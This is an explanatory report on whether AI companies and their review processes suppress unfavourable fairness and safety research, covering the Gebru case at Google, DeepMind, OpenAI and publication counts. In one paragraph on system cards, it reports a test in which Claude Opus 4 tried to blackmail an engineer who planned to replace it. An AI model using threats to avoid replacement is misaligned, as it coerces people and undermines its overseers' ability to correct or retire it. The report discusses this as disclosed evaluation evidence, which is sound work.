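Apollo's terms are the clearest about publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

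thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also saw the agreements as a retreat. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

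Goodfire's work brings outside interpretability researchers into a closed lab, something published tools such as Gemma Scope can't do. Goodfire promises to publish what it learns, but the main readers will be OpenAI's own staff, so the public may see only a small part. Neither company has described an assignment that is mainly about fairness. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot gives worse advice to one group of users still depends on what its developer releases.

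Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants’ audits* proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold when publication could enable harm. The company could correct errors and point out dangerous details, and the published report would record the reasons for each redaction and any serious disagreement. The same procedure could work for trade secrets and for a company's own fairness papers. But the reviewer would have to see the full text, and the company would have to accept the decision. The company can refuse under a voluntary accord, so the proposal probably needs a law to enforce it.

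## Whether company review removes unfavourable findings

Outside control over publication matters most if companies use their own reviews to remove findings they dislike. Google's reviewers softened at least three papers in 2020, and its managers ordered researchers to withdraw a fourth or take their names off it. It is much harder to say how often companies do this, because most of the evidence comes from employees unhappy enough to talk to a journalist.

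### Google's list of sensitive topics

Dave and Dastin revealed Google's sensitive-topics review in Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (December 2020). They cited internal web pages explaining the policy and three employees who said it had begun in June. Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public-relations staff before pursuing a listed subject, so the policy could affect what people studied as well as what they wrote.

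Google's list of sensitive topics had dozens of entries. Some, such as China, Iran and COVID-19, are delicate for any large company. Others, such as location data and systems that recommend web content, are close to Google's business. The list also included studies of bias in Google's own services and work that sorts people by race, gender or political affiliation. Researchers have to sort people by gender to compare how a system treats men and women, so the list covered much fairness research.

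Google said on one of its internal pages that seemingly inoffensive projects were increasingly raising "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". Lawyers have good reasons to read some papers before publication, but an accurate finding about a faulty product is also a reputational issue. Google declined to comment on the story.

### What changed in three papers

The best-documented case is a paper on recommender systems, the software that chooses what to show each user on services like YouTube. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they shouldn't hide from the real challenges. The authors had raised concerns in the draft that such systems can promote disinformation and unfair results and lead to political polarization. In the published paper, they wrote that the systems can promote "accurate information,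 fairness, and diversity of content".

Both statements can be true, since a recommender system can spread accurate or false information depending on its design. But the published version omitted the one about false information, which might have worried readers about YouTube. The draft had mentioned YouTube, but one author told reviewers that they had removed all references to Google products. Dave and Dastin saw the draft, and someone read them the correspondence.

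The second paper was about AI for understanding a foreign language. According to a single source, the authors softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate after company reviewers asked them to. They still say in the published text that they used Google Translate and, in a separate sentence, that they had to "review and fix inaccurate translations". The change was small, because a careful reader can still infer that Google Translate made mistakes.

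The third paper showed that a language model can repeat parts of its training text, including personal data and a page from a Harry Potter novel. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the draft had described how this could infringe copyright or violate European privacy law. The authors removed the discussion of legal risks after company reviews that involved more than 100 email exchanges.

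Nicholas Carlini, the study's lead author, wrote to colleagues to complain that company lawyers had played down the problems he reported and removed references to Google's own technology, according to *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite 2021, Wired). He compared this to "Big Brother stepping in".

The lawyers probably worried that if Google's own researchers wrote that a technology may break the law, somebody might quote them in court. But novelists and privacy regulators most needed that passage. Dean later listed a study of this kind under "Responsible AI" in his review of 2020, so the edited paper probably counts towards the 200 that Google advertised.

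All three papers were published, and Carlini's main experimental result stayed in. Reviewers mostly changed wording that tied a finding to Google, such as a product's name or a mention of the company's legal exposure. The recommender paper is the exception, because its authors also reversed the emphasis of their argument. In a statement that month, Dean said Google was working to improve its review process, since too many checks "can become cumbersome". His statement addressed delay, but Margaret Mitchell, who led the Ethical AI team with Gebru, had complained of censorship.

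### "Stochastic Parrots"

Gebru wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and several others. They ran no new experiments. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*, which obtained a draft from Bender, they surveyed four kinds of risk from large language models:

- Training the models uses a lot of energy and money. The authors cited an earlier estimate that training Google's BERT model once produced 1,438 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent, about as much as a return flight between New York and San Francisco. The same study put one much more elaborate training method at 626,155 pounds, about 435 times as much.
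- The collections of training text are too large for anyone to check properly for racist or sexist language.
- Work on ever larger models takes effort away from other approaches, such as systems that learn from smaller, carefully chosen data.
- Fluent machine-written text easily fools people.

Google was already using BERT in its search engine, so the paper dealt with technology that mattered to the company's main business.

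In late November, weeks after the paper's first approval, Megan Kacholia, an executive, told Gebru to retract it or remove the names of its Google authors. Kacholia then gave Gebru's manager a document listing the paper's faults and told him to read it to Gebru but not send it. According to Gebru's notes, the reviewers thought that the paper treated some subjects "casually" and was too bleak. They also claimed that Google had designed its own uses of language models to avoid the problems described. Gebru replied with six pages, asking how she could revise the paper. Google later told Simonite that managers had shared so little of the feedback partly because they feared Gebru would spread it around the company.

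There are several reasons to doubt that Google asked for a retraction only because of the missing research Dean complained of. The draft had 128 references, and the authors mentioned some work on making models smaller and on measuring their bias, though they argued that this work hadn't achieved enough. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that company reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review". Authors can usually add missing references in a few days, but Google asked for a retraction instead. The conference's reviewers then accepted the paper.

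Dean may still have been right that the paper was one-sided, since peer reviewers often accept one-sided papers. A company needn't endorse a survey it considers weak, but Google could have published a reply and let the authors state that the views were their own. If the authors also broke the two-week rule, as he said, that would explain why the serious review came late but not why managers wanted the paper withdrawn.

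Simonite couldn't establish exactly who had decided against the paper, or why. One employee who knew the review process said that resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising. Others suspected a turf battle with responsible AI teams that worked more closely with product groups. Researchers also told Simonite that authors can usually resolve managers' objections, so Gebru's treatment seems to have been unusual.

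Google failed to keep the paper from the public. Bender had tenure at a university, so Google couldn't order her to withdraw it. If every author had worked for Google, there might have been no draft for journalists to read or paper for the conference to accept.

### Whether Gebru resigned

The two sides describe the same events but give them different names. Gebru emailed Kacholia, offering to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process. If Google refused, she said, she would leave once she had made sure her team could cope. In a second email, to a group for women at Google Brain, she accused the company of silencing marginalised voices and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because, she said, they made no difference.

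Kacholia rejected the conditions and wrote that Gebru's employment should end "faster than your email reflects". She also cited parts of the second email as behaviour Google didn't expect from a manager. In the email that Platformer printed, Dean told staff that Google accepted Gebru's "decision to resign". Fortune (2020) reported Gebru's account that Google fired her for what she had written to the women's group.

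Gebru had offered to leave at a later date, on a condition, but Google ended her employment at once. Most people would call that a dismissal, though she was the first to raise the possibility of leaving. Whether she resigned or was dismissed has little bearing on whether Google suppresses research, because Kacholia gave the order about the paper before Gebru sent either email.

### What Google promised in February 2021

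Google finished an internal inquiry into Gebru's departure in February 2021 and declined to say what it had found. According to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021), the company promised to streamline its process for publishing research, introduce new procedures for sensitive departures, and tie part of senior executives' pay to diversity goals. Dean apologised for Google's lack of sensitivity in handling the matter, but not for the decision about the paper.

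On the same day, Google dismissed Mitchell. The company accused her of breaking its code of conduct and taking confidential documents, according to Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021). A source had told Axios that she was using automated scripts to search her own messages for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Her dismissal meant that within three months Google had lost both leaders of the team most likely to produce critical findings, though the dismissal itself didn't remove a finding.

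Gebru wrote in a tweet, quoted in The Hill's *Google AI head apologizes for dismissal of top researcher* (2021), that Google had fired her for asking for changes and was now promising some of them "without holding anyone accountable".

Google's plan to "streamline" review also meant more review for some papers. Dean told researchers that they would get firmer guidance on the company's research priorities, and a Google source told Simonite that future projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers, product teams and other experts. Papers on ordinary subjects may well have got through faster after that, but a study of bias in Google Search would have needed comments from the people who build Google Search. They know the product best and can correct factual mistakes, but they also have the most to lose from accurate criticism.

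### Blocked papers at DeepMind

DeepMind embargoed some papers and blocked others, according to the seven scientists who spoke to the Financial Times in 2025. Sherwood News reports that the lab held back unflattering results about Google's models and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's. ITdaily says managers stopped some papers on flaws in other companies' systems to avoid appearing hostile.

This doesn't fit the simplest theory of corporate censorship, that a company hides its own faults and publishes everyone else's. Perhaps DeepMind's managers expected a rival to retaliate with a paper about Gemini. If every lab withholds findings about its rivals, the public learns less about the faults of all their models, even though staff at each lab may know a competitor's weaknesses well.

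The secondary accounts of DeepMind's answer don't include a reply about the blocked comparisons. More people spoke about DeepMind than about some of the 2020 papers, but the evidence is weaker in one respect because nobody has published a blocked DeepMind paper. Dave and Dastin could compare a draft with the published text, but readers can't judge whether a blocked DeepMind paper was damning or mediocre.

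### Resignations at OpenAI

In December 2025, Wired reported on a dispute at OpenAI over research on the economic effects of AI, and eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* summarises the story. Tom Cunningham, an economist, had left that September, frustrated by limits on what he could publish. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of the team also left.

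Four sources told Wired that OpenAI had become more guarded about studies of AI's economic harms, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*. OpenAI replied that its economists still publish rigorous analysis. Neither summary identifies a study that the company withheld, so the evidence is what insiders thought was happening. Still, an economist who quits a leading AI company over limits on publication presumably found them serious.

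After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems. Dean had similarly said that Gebru's paper dwelt on harms without discussing efforts to address them. This can be a fair criticism of a single paper, but if reviewers ask for balance only when a paper is critical, the company's published research will look more favourable than its researchers' drafts, even if each request is reasonable. None of the accounts of Google or OpenAI describes a reviewer asking for more about harms.

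### Google in 2026

In August 2026 Quartz reported that Google would move its AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs division. Darth Sahara's Russian summary, *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), describes the team as 90 specialists who assess the risks of Gemini, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The division they were to join in September handles public policy and government relations. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that some staff feared for the team's independence and its ability to identify risks in new models.

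Google's Helen King said the company would continue to support outside publication, and the reports of the move don't describe a blocked paper. Policy staff had also been reviewing sensitive papers since 2020, so lobbyists' colleagues could already comment on research before the move. But the researchers are now in the same division as people whose job is to persuade governments, which some of their findings could make harder.

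In November, the Washington Post described the dispute over DeepMind contracts in Britain that bar staff for life from criticising Google. Its reporters reviewed the contracts and spoke to two current employees. One of them said in NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* that the public "often" learns about harms only when staff speak out.

The dispute had begun in October, when Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had resigned over Google's military work, told the BBC about the clause. According to IBTimes UK, Andreas Kirsch, a former colleague, posted the clause's text from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. Colleagues then checked their own contracts, and dozens joined an internal discussion of the clause.

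British law gives staff some protection beyond Google's promise not to enforce the ban against people who leave. It voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, which must be in the public interest and tend to show something like a crime, a breach of the law or a danger to health and safety. A researcher whose managers had removed an awkward but harmless-looking comparison from a paper couldn't be sure of qualifying. The contracts aren't evidence that Google removed any finding, but they make it less likely that the public would hear about a removal.

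### Unfavourable findings that companies published

Companies sometimes allow unfavourable findings to be published. In February 2018, while Gebru worked at Microsoft, she and Joy Buolamwini of MIT published *Gender Shades*, a study of software that guesses a person's gender from a photo. The products they tested, including Microsoft's, were nearly perfect for white men, but some made mistakes on as many as 35% of dark-skinned women. Gebru had given her bosses little warning. A product manager questioned her about the study, but she faced no further challenge, and Microsoft's research lab then promoted a New York Times article about it on its homepage. Simonite attributes this to the lab's relative isolation from the rest of the business, which Microsoft intended to give researchers freedom.

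Twitter went further in 2021 and published a study of its product by its own staff. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Ferenc Huszár and colleagues used an experiment that the company had been running since 2016. Twitter had kept a randomly chosen group, including nearly 2 million daily active accounts, on a chronological feed. The researchers compared how far politicians' posts spread in that group and among users with algorithmic feeds.

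If a party's posts reach 100 people in a group without the algorithm and 150 in an equally large sample of people with it, the algorithm has amplified them by 50%. In Canada, the researchers measured amplification of 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives. The algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries they studied, but they didn't establish why.

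The study's result was awkward for a company that wanted to look neutral, but it also helped Twitter answer American conservatives' long-standing accusation that it suppressed them. This openness did not last. After Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, Twitter laid off most of the ethics team that had worked on such questions.

Developers also report failures in system cards, the documents on testing and risks that they issue with new models. In its card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), Anthropic described a test in which the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails showing that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. Even when the emails stated that the replacement shared its values, the model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs.

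No outsider could have forced Anthropic to publish that number. Its publication shows that a company can release very unflattering results about its newest product. But Anthropic chose the test, and a developer that presents itself as careful may gain from describing dangers openly. Equal frankness about ordinary faults, such as worse medical advice for people who write in dialect, would be more telling, because those faults drive customers away and don't make the company look vigilant.

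### How much might be missing

The three papers that Reuters described make up less than 0.3% of Google's output of more than 1,000 papers. But most of that output was on subjects such as chip design and quantum physics, where a public-relations officer would have little to object to. If all three belong to the 200 papers on responsible AI, they make up 1.5% of that group.

Reporters don't hear about every case, either. If they learned of one in ten, Google softened 30 of its 200 papers, or 15%. The policy also began only in June, so if Google published those papers evenly over the year, about 100 came out under the policy, and both percentages double.

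Even 100 is probably too many, because reviewers have nothing to soften in a paper that introduces a better fairness measure. We want to know what share of unfavourable findings the company altered. Nobody has counted the unfavourable findings, but suppose there were 40 among the 200.

| Papers that could have been affected | Share, if the three known cases are all there were | Share, if one case in ten became known |
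|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 outputs | Under 0.3% | Under 3% |
| 200 responsible AI papers | 1.5% | 15% |
| 100 of those, published after June | 3% | 30% |
| 40 with unfavourable findings (invented figure) | 7.5% | 75% |

The three papers are therefore compatible with both a company that hardly ever interferes and one that edits most unfavourable findings. The range is wide because two of the inputs, the rate of discovery and the number of unfavourable findings, are guesses.

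The share of cases that came out in 2020 may have been unusually large, and higher than one in ten, because more than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter protesting Gebru's departure and reporters were looking for this kind of story. The share is probably smaller in a quiet year, with staff who believe their contracts forbid criticism. DeepMind's later rules were also stricter, which is another reason not to apply an estimate for 2020 to 2026.

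The table also gives mild and serious changes equal weight, so a vaguer sentence about Google Translate counts as much as the rewritten passage on recommender systems. It covers only published papers. If Google had also blocked 20 papers on responsible AI, any calculation based on published papers would leave out 9% of the 220 that researchers finished.

### Studies that researchers never start

A researcher who expects trouble from company review may choose another subject, which leaves no draft to compare with a published paper and no reviewer's email to leak.

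If reviewers alter few of a company's papers, the company can be strict or tolerant, because strict review can lead researchers to drop studies before writing them up. Suppose ten researchers at a company each think of a study that might show bias in its search engine. Six expect a long fight with the lawyers and drop the idea. The other four write papers, and reviewers soften one. Reviewers have altered 25% of the drafts, but the public has lost all or part of seven of the ten studies. If the company made its review harsher, nine researchers might drop their ideas, and the tenth might write something so cautious that reviewers approve it unchanged. The share of altered drafts would then fall to zero, although the public would know even less.

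Mitchell's first publication at Google, well before the sensitive-topics review, is a mild real-life example. She wanted to make face software work equally well for people of different races and genders, and she chose to detect smiles partly because they have positive associations. She still had to go through rounds of meetings with lawyers. Google's first paper on fairness in machine learning had already waited for months while managers debated whether the company should discuss discrimination at all. From Simonite's description, this was almost certainly the paper in which Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity. Colleagues who saw both delays had reason to think that a study of a less pleasant subject would take even longer.

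Bender feared that Google's treatment of Gebru would have "a chilling effect" on research into AI ethics. It probably had some effect, but nobody has measured it. Some of what looks like self-censorship is ordinary prudence, since university researchers also avoid subjects that are hard to fund or publish. A company can discourage a study by not providing computing time for it, even if nobody intends to hide a result.

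In April 2021, some founding editors of a new AI ethics journal called on industry researchers to disclose who had vetted their papers and how. This would help readers judge published papers. To learn about unpublished ones, someone would have to ask researchers in confidence which studies they had decided against, and why.

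## How much fairness and interpretability research companies publish

Several teams have counted the studies that companies published and found that a few large companies publish a good deal of research on fairness and interpretability, while most AI companies publish little or none. Nobody can count the studies that researchers decided against. The leading labs also seem to have moved from studying bias towards studying alignment, the work of making an AI system behave as its developers intend.

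These teams describe what they collected and how they sorted it, so readers can work out what each number leaves out. Google does not do this for its own totals.

### Most AI companies publish very little

*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed et al., 2024) is the largest count of this research. Ahmed and colleagues started with 1,771 companies that held at least one American AI patent. They collected the companies' 679,919 peer-reviewed papers from 2010 to 2022, on every subject, from Scopus, a database of academic publications. For comparison, they also collected about 5.3 million papers from 100 leading universities.

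The researchers then identified the papers on responsible AI, which they define as research on AI's ethical and social implications. Keywords alone work badly for this because a search for "fairness" also finds papers on sharing a WiFi network fairly, so they trained a program on papers from FAccT and two similar conferences. It classified each paper mostly by its abstract, and partly by its title and where it appeared. When they checked 500 of its classifications by hand, 92.4% were right. They also tried a long list of keywords from experts and, separately, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and both produced the same overall pattern.

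Of the 1,771 companies, 519 had published at least one AI paper. Only about 180 of those (34.5%) had published anything on responsible AI in 13 years. Some of the rest may have had little reason to. A company that uses AI to predict when factory pumps will fail, for example, has few fairness questions to study.

The evidence on start-ups covers all kinds of AI research. In July 2026, Quentin Loisel, Alejandro Sandoval-Lentisco and John Ioannidis released a preprint on 317 AI start-ups valued at more than $1 billion, the same study that found few regular authors at OpenAI. According to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*, 166 of the companies, or 52.4%, had never led a paper. At least 52.4% had therefore never led one on fairness or interpretability.

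News reports disagree about when a company counts as having led a publication. 许 writes that a company researcher had to be the first or corresponding author, while Grasso (2026), in the Italian news article *Valgono miliardi, ma non pubblicano ricerche*, says first or last author. On either definition, a start-up gets no credit for an employee in the middle of a university team's author list. The researchers found 2,077 qualifying publications, a third of them preprints. Sixteen companies produced 59.9% of the publications and received 92% of the citations.

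Herald Business also reports that the start-ups led only 950 of the 919,486 AI papers published worldwide in 2025, about one in a thousand. That share is a poor measure of how often they publish, because the worldwide count includes work from universities and companies everywhere. If each of the 317 start-ups had led three papers that year, a respectable number for a small company, their total would have been almost the same. The concentration of papers in a few companies is better evidence of how rarely the others publish.

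Ioannidis compares the start-ups with Theranos, a blood-testing company that reached a valuation of $9 billion without peer-reviewed evidence that its technology worked. He asks how outsiders can judge a company's claims if it publishes nothing in the scientific literature. Investors don't seem to mind, since a start-up's valuation had almost no correlation (0.017) with its number of papers.

Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, said that where a company publishes matters less than whether it releases enough code, data or model weights for others to check its work. Some of the 166 may have done so through the blog posts and technical reports that the study left out. The study also excludes Google, Meta and Microsoft, because it covers only privately held companies. Grasso adds that the Chinese start-ups published more consistently than the American ones.

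### Company research compared with university research

Ahmed and colleagues counted the responsible AI papers published by the 100 companies with the most papers on conventional AI. On average, these companies published fewer than universities with a similar amount of AI research, and they still lagged when frequently cited papers were given more weight. IBM, Google and Microsoft were exceptions, publishing responsible AI research at rates comparable to those of elite universities.

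Conference papers show a similar difference. From 2018 to 2022, the share of papers with a company author stayed between 20% and 23% at three responsible AI conferences. At ten leading conventional AI conferences, it rose from 29% to 37%.

According to Ahmed and colleagues, however, the 2022 edition of Stanford's AI Index, an annual report on the field, found that company co-authored papers at leading responsible AI conferences had increased by 71% in a year. Both findings can be true because this one concerns the number of company papers, while the other concerns their share of the total. If a conference grows from 100 papers to 170 and companies keep a 22% share, the number of company papers rises from 22 to about 37.

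Ahmed and colleagues also found that 33 companies presented research at FAccT, while more than 250 presented at each of the ten conventional conferences. The conventional conferences are much larger, which makes this comparison less informative. The sample includes 106,012 papers from them and 851 from the three responsible AI conferences.

The few companies that take part have a lot of influence. Half of the 50 most-cited papers at the responsible AI conferences had at least one company author. Google's researchers contributed to ten of the 50 and Microsoft's to nine.

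Fairness and interpretability are a large part of companies' responsible AI research, which Ahmed and colleagues call "narrow". They compared 391 responsible AI papers written entirely by company researchers with 10,408 written entirely by university researchers. The company papers concentrated on bias, algorithmic fairness, explainable AI and how people work with AI systems, and dealt less often with human rights, the environment and broader moral questions. This fits Whittaker's complaint that companies treat discrimination as an engineering problem.

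The topic comparison omits papers that company and university researchers wrote together. It would miss papers like Gender Shades, a study of facial analysis software by Buolamwini at MIT and Gebru at Microsoft. If researchers take on more awkward subjects when they have an outside co-author, the comparison makes company research look narrower than it is.

Ahmed and colleagues also examined more than 32 million citations from American patents to scientific papers for signs that companies use responsible AI research in their inventions. They found that companies' patents rarely cite this research. Patents are an imperfect guide to products, since an engineer can correct a biased model without inventing anything patentable. The study's set of 141,770 AI patents also ends in 2018, the first year for which the study includes papers from the responsible AI conferences, so the patents could hardly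 have cited most of those papers.

### Safety papers on generative AI

The count by Ahmed and colleagues ends in 2022, as chatbots were becoming a mass product. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers only generative AI, from January 2020 to March 2025. It compares five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities.

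Strauss and colleagues searched OpenAlex, a free database of research, for titles and abstracts with terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer". OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, so they also collected papers and research blog posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They didn't do this for Meta, so they probably undercount its output.

Next they looked for papers on "safety and reliability", a much wider category than fairness and interpretability. It includes any research that identifies or reduces harm from AI or makes a model more reliable. They filtered 9,439 papers on generative AI by keyword and had an OpenAI model check which ones belonged, which left 1,178.

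| | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability | 795 | 383 |
| "All generative AI" | 6,104 | 2,157 |

The second row's label, "All generative AI", is misleading. The row adds up to 8,261 papers, and reaches 9,439 only when the 1,178 safety papers are added, so the label must mean all the other papers. Safety and reliability papers therefore made up 15% of the companies' papers (383 of 2,540) and 12% of the universities' (795 of 6,899). Taking the label literally would mean dividing 383 by 2,157, which wrongly gives 18% for the companies.

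These figures count a paper with one company author the same as a paper written entirely inside the company. Strauss and colleagues correct for this with fractional authorship, which divides the credit for each paper equally among its authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half the paper and half its citations. If only one of 40 authors works there, OpenAI gets a fortieth of each.

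After this adjustment, the companies have 255 safety papers out of 1,527 (about 17%), and the universities have 438 out of 3,578 (about 12%). These shares hardly change, but the companies' part of the combined safety literature rises from 33% to 37%, because their safety papers had fewer outside authors. The method counts every author equally, so someone who commented on a draft gets as much credit as the person who ran the experiments.

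Company papers were also cited far more often, averaging 78 citations each across all generative AI research, compared with 22 for university papers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities. But citation totals depend heavily on a few famous papers. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that their data seem to omit an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations. Including it would raise OpenAI's total of 17,709 by almost three-quarters.

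They also found signs that public output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They suggest that DeepMind may have published less for competitive reasons, and its move from pure research to building Gemini probably contributed. Output also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which had no chatbot to protect, so some of the decline must have another cause.

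### From bias to alignment

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies have paid less attention to bias in recent years, while their research on alignment and on testing models has accelerated. Throughout, companies gave low priority to work on policy and on what AI systems do after release. These trends concern published papers on generative AI, so they don't show what happened to fairness research on other systems, such as face recognition or credit scoring.

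Strauss and colleagues write that ethics and bias research is far more prominent at universities, which fits their evidence better than their claim elsewhere that it "now only receives attention from academic researchers". The second claim is too strong because their chart of paper numbers gives no figure for categories with fewer than 10 papers after the authorship adjustment. A lab could have published nine papers on bias without getting a number in the chart.

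The sorting method may also exaggerate the decline. An OpenAI model put each paper into only one of eight categories, based on its title and abstract. Suppose researchers ask a chatbot for salary advice under different names and find that it recommends lower figures to women. Their paper could go under "ethics and bias" or "testing and evaluation". If they then train the chatbot to give equal advice, their next paper could count as "alignment". Strauss and colleagues found several papers on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users, under alignment and other headings, and had to list them separately.

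Companies may also have changed how they think about bias. Strauss and colleagues argue that labs increasingly treat it as part of a model's personality, which they can shape before release, and less as a pattern of unequal errors to measure once the model is in use. Someone reading only the abstract would mistake research written in those terms for alignment research. But a job applicant might not learn from it whether a screening system rejects qualified women more often than qualified men.

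Companies may also have moved some bias tests from papers to system cards, which Strauss and colleagues exclude, so their study would miss those tests. But a table of scores in a system card usually contains less than a paper, which explains the method and compares it with alternatives.

Strauss and colleagues think commercial incentives and concern about existential risk are the main causes. Their data can't confirm this, because counting papers doesn't show why researchers wrote them, and company review may have removed or discouraged some work on bias. The commercial explanation is plausible for training with human feedback, which is a large part of alignment research. Delaney and colleagues point out that researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful. A company can therefore justify the work to both its safety staff and its sales staff.

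Strauss and colleagues also searched for keywords to see how often papers dealt with particular uses and risks, including in areas where unequal treatment can do serious damage. After the authorship adjustment, only 9 company papers mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, compared with 53 university papers. For hiring, recruiting, advertising and marketing together, the counts were 5 company papers and 16 university papers.

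Much of the difference is due to universities publishing more than twice as many papers overall. The medical terms appear in 0.6% of company papers and 1.5% of university papers, which is still a large gap. For hiring and advertising, the shares are close, at 0.3% and 0.4%. Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors, accounted for 1.6% of company papers and 0.8% of university papers. Companies have an obvious reason to study inaccurate answers, since they annoy every customer.

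### Whether interpretability has replaced fairness

Interpretability makes up a large share of the safety research that leading labs publish. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Nineteen of them, or 24%, were about mechanistic interpretability. Only research on human feedback had more, with 31 papers. Another 10 were about robustness to unusual or hostile inputs, and 9 were about tests for dangerous abilities.

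Delaney and colleagues don't include fairness among their categories. They define safe development as building systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents, which excludes an ordinary study of biased loan decisions. If the three companies had published 100 fairness papers in those years, the interpretability share would still have been 24%. The study therefore can't show that interpretability has displaced fairness, though people who quote the percentage without the definition might assume it does.

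The count includes only papers that appeared on one of the companies' websites or whose first author listed one of the companies as an affiliation. It leaves out unpublished research and research that a company shared in another form. It also excludes Google Brain's work from before the group merged with DeepMind in April 2023, although Google did much of its early interpretability research there. Because the counts are small, a few missing papers can change them noticeably. Delaney and colleagues had to correct their first version after errors in their code left out relevant papers.

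Strauss and colleagues include interpretability among their eight categories, but they single out alignment and testing as the subjects that accelerated. They say their results broadly confirm those of Delaney and colleagues. Both teams report that human feedback and similar methods take up much of the labs' effort. But only Strauss and colleagues counted fairness research, so the other study can't confirm that it declined.

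The word "interpretability" also covers different kinds of research. Many of the company papers in Ahmed and colleagues' earlier data concern explainable AI, which often means giving a user or regulator a reason for a particular decision. The mechanistic work that Delaney and colleagues counted usually has less to do with individual decisions. A lab could publish more about a network's internal features while publishing less that would help a rejected loan applicant understand the result.

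Delaney and colleagues suggest that one reason for companies to keep working on interpretability is that many governments were considering rules that would require explanations of AI decisions in important settings. They add that research that helps a company meet such rules may also help it prevent accidents. Similar pressure could support fairness research where discrimination law applies, but a company can comply by testing its product privately without writing a paper.

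Judging by these counts, research on bias has probably declined relative to research on alignment and testing in the leading labs' published work on generative AI. It is less clear that it has declined relative to interpretability. A smaller share doesn't have to mean fewer papers. If a lab publishes 40 safety papers in one year, 10 of them on bias, and 100 a few years later, again with 10 on bias, the share falls from 25% to 10%.

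### Why the counts seem to conflict

Ahmed and colleagues found that companies lag behind universities in responsible AI research. Strauss and colleagues found that companies devote a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than universities do. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because "responsible AI" and "safety" are not the same thing.

Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from their different definitions. The table shows how each study would probably treat four hypothetical publications, assuming the study covers the company and year and a company researcher led the work.

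| Publication | Ahmed and colleagues | Strauss and colleagues | Delaney and colleagues | Loisel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article on bias in a simple loan model | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Preprint on bias in a language model | Doesn't count | Counts | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Conference paper on training a chatbot with human feedback | Probably doesn't count as responsible AI | Counts | Counts | Counts |
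| Blog post on a language model's internal computation | Doesn't count | Counts if from Anthropic or OpenAI | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

Whether a study counts research on human feedback has the largest effect on its results. Human feedback was the biggest category in Delaney and colleagues' count, and Strauss and colleagues include it under safety, but Ahmed and colleagues looked for research on ethical and social questions. A company that published 50 papers on human feedback and none on fairness would do well in the first two studies and badly in the third.

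The three studies also covered different companies, so their findings could all be correct for their own samples. Strauss and colleagues picked five leaders in AI research, while Ahmed and colleagues averaged over 100 companies, most of which publish less on responsible AI than Google or Microsoft. The start-up study includes hundreds of companies that may build their products on other people's models and have little research to report.

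### What developers report about their models

A company can publish many papers on fairness without disclosing how its newest model performs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) looks at that disclosure and finds that developers of the most advanced models rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of qualities such as fairness and safety. (HAI is Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.)

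AI News describes the report's table of these benchmarks as mostly empty. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two of them, and only GPT-5.2 had a result for StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model resists attempts to get harmful answers from it. Most of the models had no reported results on benchmarks for fairness, security and human agency. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, which the table doesn't cover.

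*A view from DC*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, contrasts "spotty" reporting on responsible AI with the detailed results that almost every leading developer gives for its models' abilities. A high score for coding or mathematics attracts customers in a way that a good fairness score may not.

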